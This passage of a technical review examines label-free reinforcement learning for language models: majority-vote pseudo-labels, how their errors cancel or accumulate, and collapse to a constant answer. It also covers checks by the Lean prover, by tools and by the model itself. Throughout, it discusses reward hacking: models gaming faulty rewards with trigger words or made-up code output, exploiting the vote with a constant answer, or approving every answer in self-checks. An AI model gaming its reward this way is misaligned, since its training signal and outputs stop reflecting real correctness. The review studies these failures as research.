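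A cosine near 1 does not rule out a small, consistent error from the votes. If the votes added a constant push perpendicular to the gold update and a tenth its size, the cosine would still be 0.995, which is inside all five intervals. Some of the agreement may also come from formatting. Only 67% of the starting model's responses had a readable answer, and both rewards gave the rest 0, so both would have trained the model to finish and box its answer.

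The comparison also leaves out the 92 of 256 questions on which every rollout had the same gold reward, because these produce no gold update to compare with. They include the questions the model never got right, where the vote can reinforce a stock answer without any correct rollouts to compete with it. Including all 256 questions raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, but the corrected cosine was still 0.985, so even on this wider set there was no clear sign of a large shared error before training.

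### The same number of errors in two patterns

The most convincing experiment reversed some of the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses, either at random or by a rule that withheld rewards from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest incorrect ones.

| Share of rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, at random | Corrected cosine, by rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
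| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

At 31%, the rule's update pointed slightly away from the gold update. Wilson and colleagues found the same contrast on the other models. The random figure at 31% has no interval because the updates were too noisy to estimate one reliably.

"Harmless" here means only that the direction of the expected update is unchanged. Reversing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards at random shrinks that update by a fraction $2\varepsilon$, so at 30% the model gets 40% of the gold signal plus noise. Whether it can still learn from that depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, versus 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed.

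The size of the errors matters as well as their coherence, and so does whether they point across the gold update or along it. A learned reward model, which scores responses by qualities it was trained to prefer, had more coherent errors than the length rule, but its corrected cosine was 0.982.

Training runs with deliberately faulty rewards support the general point. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors in the reward mostly slowed learning. In other runs, any response that contained a chosen word also earned full reward. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off early. When it was "python", they wrote code with made-up output, and accuracy fell to near zero. The starting models rarely triggered the faulty rewards,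 so the initial error rate did little to predict these outcomes.

Two other papers seem to attribute the harm to wrong labels themselves. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose labels were all wrong answers from the model itself. They first removed the 16% of supposedly wrong labels in an earlier dataset that were actually right. On MATH-500, the model scored 9 points lower than with gold-label training, and no higher than when it was rewarded for boxing any answer. This is compatible with errors cancelling out, because if no label is right, little gold signal remains after the errors cancel.

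*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) names wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse in label-free training. But when the researchers corrected a limited number of labels, they prevented the collapse only by choosing those whose advantages differed most from the gold-label advantages. The model still collapsed when they chose labels in other ways, so counting the errors would not have predicted the outcome.

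### A constant answer as a shared error

Wilson and colleagues don't analyse collapse, so this explanation is an inference from their criterion. When the vote wrongly picks 112 for 17 × 6 and 9 for the number of primes below 20, the two updates reinforce different mistakes, and across a large batch such errors can largely cancel. If the vote picks 1 for both, the updates reinforce the same answer, as does the update from every other question on which 1 wins, and their combined effect grows with batch size as fast as the useful signal.

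The criterion therefore distinguishes the two failures, which can have the same vote share. It also explains how a model can improve even when the majority answer is wrong on most of its questions, as long as the wrong answers have nothing in common.

Some evidence suggests that a model can pass from one state to the other. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had a corrected cosine of 0.998 before training, is also the model that Ye and colleagues trained until it answered "1" to everything. They compared the vote's errors in that run with independent random noise and concluded that a bias in the current policy explained the failure better. The two studies used different questions and settings, so nobody has yet measured coherence throughout a single collapsing run.

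### How the errors could start to add up

A shared error can be too weak to notice in any one batch and still outweigh the random errors over many batches. In the two-parameter example, suppose four of the 40 wrong labels always push up and the other 36 push up or down at random. In one step, the shared push is 4 and the random part is about 6. After 100 steps, the shared push has grown to 400, but the random part only to about 60.

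Wilson and colleagues looked for this kind of build-up by comparing the vote's errors at steps 3 to 11. The average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates. The accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the error by 1.51. When they gave each step's error a random sign, which removes any shared direction, the power was 0.540 and the factor 1.45. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.005$).

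They don't report what the shared part is. It could be something other than a preference for one answer, such as a tendency towards shorter responses, since Zhang and colleagues saw vote-trained models collapse to short outputs in the *Co-rewarding* experiments.

At this level, the shared error wouldn't overwhelm the gold signal. If the alignments stayed at 0.030 and 0.400, the accumulated error would settle at about 7% to 17% of the accumulated gold signal, given the sizes measured at the three checkpoints. A collapse would require the errors to become more coherent or the gold signal to weaken.

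Fresh votes could cause the first of these through the feedback loop that Ye and colleagues describe. As "1" wins on more questions, shared errors become more numerous and more coherent. The arithmetic experiments lacked this feedback because the faulty reward for a word was fixed. Egashira and colleagues found that rare triggers linked to wrong answers tended to fade because correct responses earned reward more often. A rare "1" may fade in the same way unless it first becomes common enough to win votes. Ding similarly derives a threshold for collapse, measured in the number of questions, when many questions share a parameter.

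Small batches may contribute to collapse. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the part of the gold signal common to all questions outweighs the question-specific part only in batches larger than about 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. The SRT runs used 16 questions per step. Small batches aren't necessary for collapse, though, because Ye and colleagues used batches of 128 and training still collapsed.

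The vote-trained run's entropy rose sharply after step 15, a possible warning sign because entropy also rose sharply when SRT collapsed on DAPO. But at step 20 the errors were still no more aligned than under a random reward, the corrected cosine was 1.000, and misdirection had fallen from 0.43 at the start to 0.24. Either entropy rises before the errors become shared, or it rose here for some other reason. The researchers say they did not analyse this stage.

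The run was too short to settle the matter. It lasted 26 steps, with two updates per step, and the analysis stops at step 20. It drew 6,656 questions in total, about 23% of the training set. SRT's accuracy on DAPO peaked after a similar number of questions, but after several hundred updates. The measurements therefore cover the early phase, when vote training usually works anyway.

### Where the two runs ended

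Even in this short run, the nearly identical directions didn't lead to identical models. On MATH-500 at step 20, the accuracy of single responses had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. The gap was wider for the majority of 64 responses:

| Model | Majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 74.7% |
| Trained on votes, step 20 | 77.2% |
| Trained on gold labels, step 20 | 84.5% |

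The vote-trained model mostly became more likely to give, in a single attempt, the answer it would already have reached by voting. It also corrected some wrong majority answers on problems outside its training set. Of the 66 hardest-level problems with a wrong majority answer at the start, 13 had a correct one by step 20, while 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap with gold labels, so leftover noise within each batch probably isn't the cause. Wilson and colleagues don't explain the gap. Errors that build up from step to step and the questions left out of the comparison are both obvious possible causes. All the training runs used a single Qwen model.

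### Labels from the frozen starting model

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the labels could come from the starting model instead of the current one. At step 20, they took the vote-trained model's responses and scored them against each set of majority answers:

| | Current model's votes | Starting model's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct majority | 35% | 33% |
| Share of the gold update delivered | 98% | 63% |
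| Misdirection | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Angle from the gold update | 14° | 25° |

The old labels were almost as accurate but much less useful. One likely reason is that a stored label has no effect once the policy stops giving that answer. If the starting model voted for 112 on 17 × 6 and the current rollouts are split between 102 and 96, no rollout matches the label, so every reward is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. A fresh vote would have reinforced one of the two current answers.

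The researchers conclude that labels must come from the current policy. This seems to conflict with SRT's frozen-label run, which stayed stable and did about as well as the run with fresh votes. But the 63% figure describes a single update, and smaller steps in roughly the right direction may reach the same result, only more slowly. Shafayat and colleagues trained their models for far longer, long enough for the frozen-label run to catch up and for the fresh votes to go wrong.

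The trade-off is that fresh labels deliver more of the gold update, but stored labels don't change if the policy drifts towards "1". Wilson and colleagues did not train a model on the stored labels to see how much stability it gained.

Two 2026 papers report a similar trade-off in self-distillation, in which a model (the student) learns to imitate a copy of itself (the teacher). In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, a student that learned from a frozen snapshot scored 72.1% on a set of 390 competition problems. When the teacher shared the student's current parameters, the score was zero. The model did not collapse to a uniform answer; within five steps, every response ran to the length limit without a readable answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* found that a frozen teacher was stable but consistently did worse than one that slowly followed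 the student, while using the student itself as the teacher made training diverge. The moving teacher in *Co-rewarding* also did better than a frozen one.

Stored labels can be wrong on every question without causing a collapse. Zhu and Kang trained a model on such labels, and its single responses were still more accurate than the starting model's. When they replaced the labels with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell below the starting model's by between 7 and 28 points, depending on the test. The random labels had nothing in common except being whole numbers, but that may have been enough to push the model toward guessing, since guessing a number sometimes earns a reward while working out the answer almost never does.

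## Letting a proof checker or a tool overrule the vote

Stored labels stop a fixed answer from earning full reward, but they can't improve as the model does. Another option is to keep taking fresh votes and use a check outside the model to decide whether to reward the winning answer. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its own formal language.

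They also describe how a model can exploit the vote by repeatedly putting a common symbol in the answer box to maximise agreement. They offer this as a remark about the vote reward rather than a result from a run, and they print no responses from a collapsed model.

### From a vote to a proof

JURY-RL handles each question as follows:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts, and the program takes the most common answer. It doesn't check any of the others.
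2. A 32-billion-parameter model, Goedel-Formalizer-V2, translates the question and this answer into a Lean statement, making up to eight attempts. For 17 × 6 and 102, the statement would be that 17 × 6 = 102.
3. A second model of the same size, QwQ, compares the translations with the original and selects one it judges faithful.
4. A third, Goedel-Prover-V2, makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, stopping when Lean accepts one.
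5. If Lean accepts a proof, rollouts with the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.
6. If every attempt fails, the program uses a replacement reward called ResZero (short for Residual-Zero).

ResZero is needed because the obvious alternatives are poor. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the ordinary vote, and giving every rollout 0 would mean learning nothing from the question. ResZero instead penalises the majority slightly and ranks the dissenting rollouts by how much they agree with each other:

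$$r_i = \begin{cases} -cv + cv^2 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ gives the majority answer} \\ v\,(z_i - \bar{z}) + cv^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the vote share, and $c$, which was 0.01 in the experiments, sets the size of the penalty. For a dissenting rollout, $z_i$ is the fraction of the other dissenting rollouts that give the same answer, and $\bar{z}$ is the average of these fractions.

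The rewards in a group of $G$ rollouts always sum to zero. The differences $z_i - \bar{z}$ sum to zero on their own. The $vG$ majority rollouts lose $cv$ each, or $cv^2G$ in total, and the last term offsets this by adding $cv^2$ to each of the $G$ rollouts. That term has no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway.

Suppose eight rollouts for 17 × 6 give 112 four times, 102 three times and 96 once. No proof of 17 × 6 = 112 exists, so ResZero applies:

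| Answer | Rollouts | $z_i$ | Reward for each | Advantage | Advantage under the ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 4 | none | −0.0025 | −0.02 | +1.00 |
| 102 | 3 | 2/3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 | −1.00 |
| 96 | 1 | 0 | −0.2475 | −2.42 | −1.00 |

The update now favours the correct answer, but only because 102 was the most common minority answer. If 96 had appeared three times and 102 once, 96 would have received the +0.84 advantage instead. The update barely penalises the majority answer.

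### A constant answer under the proof check

A policy that answers 1 to everything still wins every vote, but it loses its reward at the proof stage because a false statement such as "17 × 6 = 1" has no proof. Since ResZero sums to zero, questions without a proof add nothing to the policy's average reward, whatever the rollouts' answers are. If 1 is the right answer to 3% of the questions and the translations are faithful, always answering 1 earns an average of at most 0.03, compared with 1 under the ordinary vote.

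The update also pushes against a collapse that is nearly complete. Suppose seven rollouts answer 1 and one gives the correct answer, 102. With only one dissenting rollout, the formula for $z_i$ would divide by zero, so Chen and colleagues treat that rollout's difference from the average as zero. It then gets $cv^2$, or 0.0077, and the others get −0.0011 each. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, which match those from a gold label and have the opposite signs from those of the ordinary vote. A lone wrong answer such as 96 would get the same positive advantage, but the policy would still move away from answering 1.

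The size of $c$ cancels out in this calculation, so any positive value would have the same effect. That may explain why, in one of their tests, the number of distinct answers per question fell sharply during training with $c = 0$ but stayed high with every positive value they tried.

If all eight rollouts answer 1, ResZero gives each of them $-c + c = 0$, so a fully collapsed policy doesn't change, just as under the ordinary vote. The same happens when all the rollouts agree on a question-specific mistake such as 112. The proof check therefore removes the incentive to collapse but can't reverse a collapse that has already happened.

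### Right answers without a proof

A missing proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes, including a badly formed statement, a fact missing from Lean's library and a search that ran out of time. The paper warns against treating a failed proof as evidence against the answer, but ResZero does this. If seven rollouts correctly answer 102, one answers 112 and the prover fails, ResZero gives the wrong rollout an advantage of +2.65.

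Failing to prove a correct majority answer seems to do less harm than one might expect. On the training questions, the system proved 88% of the correct majority answers. When Chen and colleagues allowed only one proof attempt, that share fell to about 30%, yet the trained model was about as accurate. One reason may be that many correct majorities are unanimous, in which case a failed proof has no effect.

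Fallback rewards also can't do much when the policy never finds the right answer. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, between 78% and 85% of the groups with a wrong majority contained no correct rollout. This is probably why checking the two or three most common answers, instead of one, didn't improve accuracy.

### Right proofs of the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original question. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many children can share 12 candies if each gets four. The answer is 3. The translation left out the condition that each child gets four and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6, and would also accept one for 1.

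In JURY-RL, only 84.5% of the majority answers that passed the check on the training questions were correct. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions whose majority answer passed rose from 53.0% to 70.7% during training, while the share whose majority answer was correct rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. At both points, more majority answers passed than were correct, even though some correct ones must have failed.

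If the system proved 88% of the correct answers throughout, wrong answers passed on about 8% of questions at the start and 11% at the end. Wrong majorities also became less common, so the fraction of them that passed would have doubled, from one in six to one in three. The policy may have been learning which wrong answers pass, or it may just have kept the mistakes the check failed to catch.

Neither would be enough for a constant answer to earn a reward on most questions, because the translations would have to let the same wrong answer pass on most of them. A poor translator could cause this. Bourigault and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter translator on MATH-500 and obtained a proof for only 28% of the problems. On inspection, only about 43% of the proofs matched the question. Some of the others proved trivial identities of the form X = X. A translator that turned every question into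 "1 = 1" would restore the full reward for a constant answer.

JURY-RL relies on QwQ to reject such statements. About 12% of the translations QwQ approved on MATH-500 were unfaithful, compared with 18% and 20% on two outside benchmarks. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) calls this the accepted-error rate and reports that its own mechanical checks had a lower rate than language-model judges.

Another safeguard is to test whether Lean also accepts a different answer for the same statement. If a question has only one answer and Lean accepts two, the translation must be wrong. Lin and colleagues trained a prover to handle several candidate answers in one attempt, and it succeeded as often as separate proofs while using about a sixth of the tokens. They tested three open translators, of which the one in JURY-RL had the fewest errors. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements across all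 three and two different answers for 5.4%. The test would catch the candy question, but it misses any translation that accepts only a single wrong answer.

### Accuracy and stability

Chen and colleagues trained three models on the 7,500 MATH problems for six passes, or about 350 steps, with 128 problems per step. Their average scores for majority voting and gold labels on nine tests are the same as those Ye and colleagues report for the same models, so JURY-RL can be compared directly with masking the answer tokens (OM-GRPO):

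| Model | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | JURY-RL | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL comes close to gold labels on all three models, but it beats the mask, which needs no prover, by less than a point. On Qwen2.5-7B, JURY-RL and gold labels tie overall, but JURY-RL scored five points higher on MMLU-Pro and lower on both AIME exams (13.8% against 18.3% in 2024, and 7.5% against 11.3% in 2025). One summary in the paper puts JURY-RL 1.5 points ahead of gold labels on mathematics with this model, although averaging the five mathematics scores in the main results puts it 1.5 points behind.

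Accuracy on 5,000 held-out MATH problems rose steadily under JURY-RL, while accuracy under majority voting was noisier and plateaued lower. Ye and colleagues used the same small Qwen3 model, problems, batch size and KL coefficient in the run that ended with "1" everywhere. The steady rise is therefore good evidence that the proof check at least delays this collapse, although six passes can't rule it out.

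The researchers also tried other rewards for questions without a proof:

| Reward when no proof is found | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Zero for every rollout | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Reward a randomly chosen answer | 30.1% | 27.8% | 37.0% |
| Reward the majority | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |

Giving zero to every rollout also takes the reward away from a constant answer, and it did only slightly worse than ResZero.

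The method in the last row gives the majority a reward of 1 with or without a proof, so it should score the same as plain voting. Yet its scores are up to seven points lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding the majority after a failed proof speeds up the collapse, but the formulas don't support that, since the rewards are identical. Chance or a different choice of checkpoint seems more likely, and either would make the small differences between methods less trustworthy.

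JURY-RL also did better than voting in test-time training. With Qwen2.5-14B, its average accuracy on five tests was 49.8%, compared with 46.2% for voting. On each AIME exam, the gain was two extra problems out of 30.

### The cost and reach of proofs

With Qwen2.5-7B, a training step took about 100 seconds using gold labels. Checking 128 new answers added about 200 seconds, while using a 72-billion-parameter model to judge them added 80. The extra time shrinks during training because the program stores each result and reuses it when the same answer to the same question wins the vote again. But this also means a wrong answer that passes once will presumably keep earning rewards.

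Besides Lean's verdict, the policy gets outside information from three 32-billion-parameter models that translate, compare and prove, and that contain far more mathematical knowledge than the models in training. A baseline that used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers as labels shows how much a larger model's knowledge helps by itself. It averaged 35.1% on the small Qwen3 model and 32.0% on Llama, about the same as JURY-RL. It was clearly worse only on Qwen2.5-7B, at 41.8%. JURY-RL needs no human answers, but for small models a stronger model's answers may be nearly as useful as proofs.

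Proofs also cover only questions that someone can state in Lean. The translator produced a well-formed statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 but only 66.7% of AIME 2025. Chen and colleagues used MATH for their main runs and five sets of test questions for test-time training, but they did not use DAPO, where voting tends to collapse sooner. A science question like the one about sucrose would be harder still to state, because the formal statement would have to include the relevant chemistry.

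### Giving checked answers more votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) uses a check that takes less compute, and still chooses the label by vote. For each rollout, a small language model writes a short Python program to solve the problem, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

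A policy that always answers 1 still gets full reward, because the winning answer must come from the rollouts. The check helps while some rollouts remain correct. If 64 rollouts for 17 × 6 are split between 1 and 102 and the check works perfectly, 102 needs 11 rollouts to win, compared with 33 under an ordinary vote.

The method beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three mathematics tests, but mostly by a few points:

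| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 15.8% | 48.9% | 73.0% |
| Checked voting | 20.8% | 50.9% | 74.6% |

The check changed the winning answer on 5% of AIME questions and 13% of MATH-500 questions. With 16 rollouts, voting with the check scored 20.0% on AIME and used 60% fewer tokens than plain voting with 64 rollouts.

The outside information here comes from running code, but a language model selects what to run, and its verdicts were right only about three-quarters of the time. About half of the gain on AIME remained when this model judged the rollouts without running any code. Disregarding every rollout that failed the check worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed, presumably because the check rejected many correct answers.

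A weaker checker can lower accuracy below that of plain voting. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model writing the code, accuracy on MATH-500 was 32.0%, compared with 34.6% for plain voting. This model often copied the answer it was supposed to check. In one published example, it wrote comments about the problem and then `print(1)`. A checker that did this consistently would give five votes to every rollout of a policy that always answers 1.

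The method covers problems that a short program can solve, and it can also use other tools. In one experiment, a logic solver checked puzzles about two characters who each either always lie or always tell the truth. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while plain voting lowered it to 48.6%. The gain suggests that the quality of the check matters more than the extra votes. None of these experiments directly tests the constant-answer exploit, because plain voting didn't reach it in any reported run.

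### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues dropped the vote and had the model check its own answers. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 4 and 5 make 23 as 3 + 4 × 5. An expression can take many attempts to find but only one calculation to check.

The model writes an expression and is then prompted to check whether the expression uses each given number exactly once and equals the target. Its true-or-false answer sets the reward. If the model applied this check correctly, a policy that always writes "1" would fail on every puzzle, because "1" leaves out the given numbers. Unlike the majority vote's reward, this reward depends on the question.

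He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Both models solved more of the 1,000 held-out puzzles with self-checking than with a confidence reward, but the researchers didn't compare self-checking with majority voting. At around step 200 the rewards became less accurate, which they attribute to the policy trying to exploit the checker. Reward accuracy then recovered to above 50%, while the number of correct solutions kept rising.

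A reward accuracy of just over 50% doesn't show that the checks were sound. If the model solved half the puzzles and approved every expression, its rewards would also be right half the time. Approving everything would earn full reward on any puzzle, so it is this method's version of the constant answer. The continued rise in correct solutions suggests the model hadn't started doing this, but a count of the wrong expressions it approved would be better evidence.

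He and colleagues argue that outside checks are safer because a compiler or proof checker doesn't get worse as the model changes. That argument doesn't apply to this experiment, because the model does the checking and the only outside information is the puzzle's numbers and target. The smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from above 60% to above 80%.

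A few lines of code could check Countdown answers perfectly, so the experiment matters mainly as a test of whether models can do the checking themselves. The approach suits questions whose answers can be checked directly, such as an equation whose solution can be substituted back in. It helps much less with "How many primes are below 20?", because the only way to check the answer is to count the primes again.
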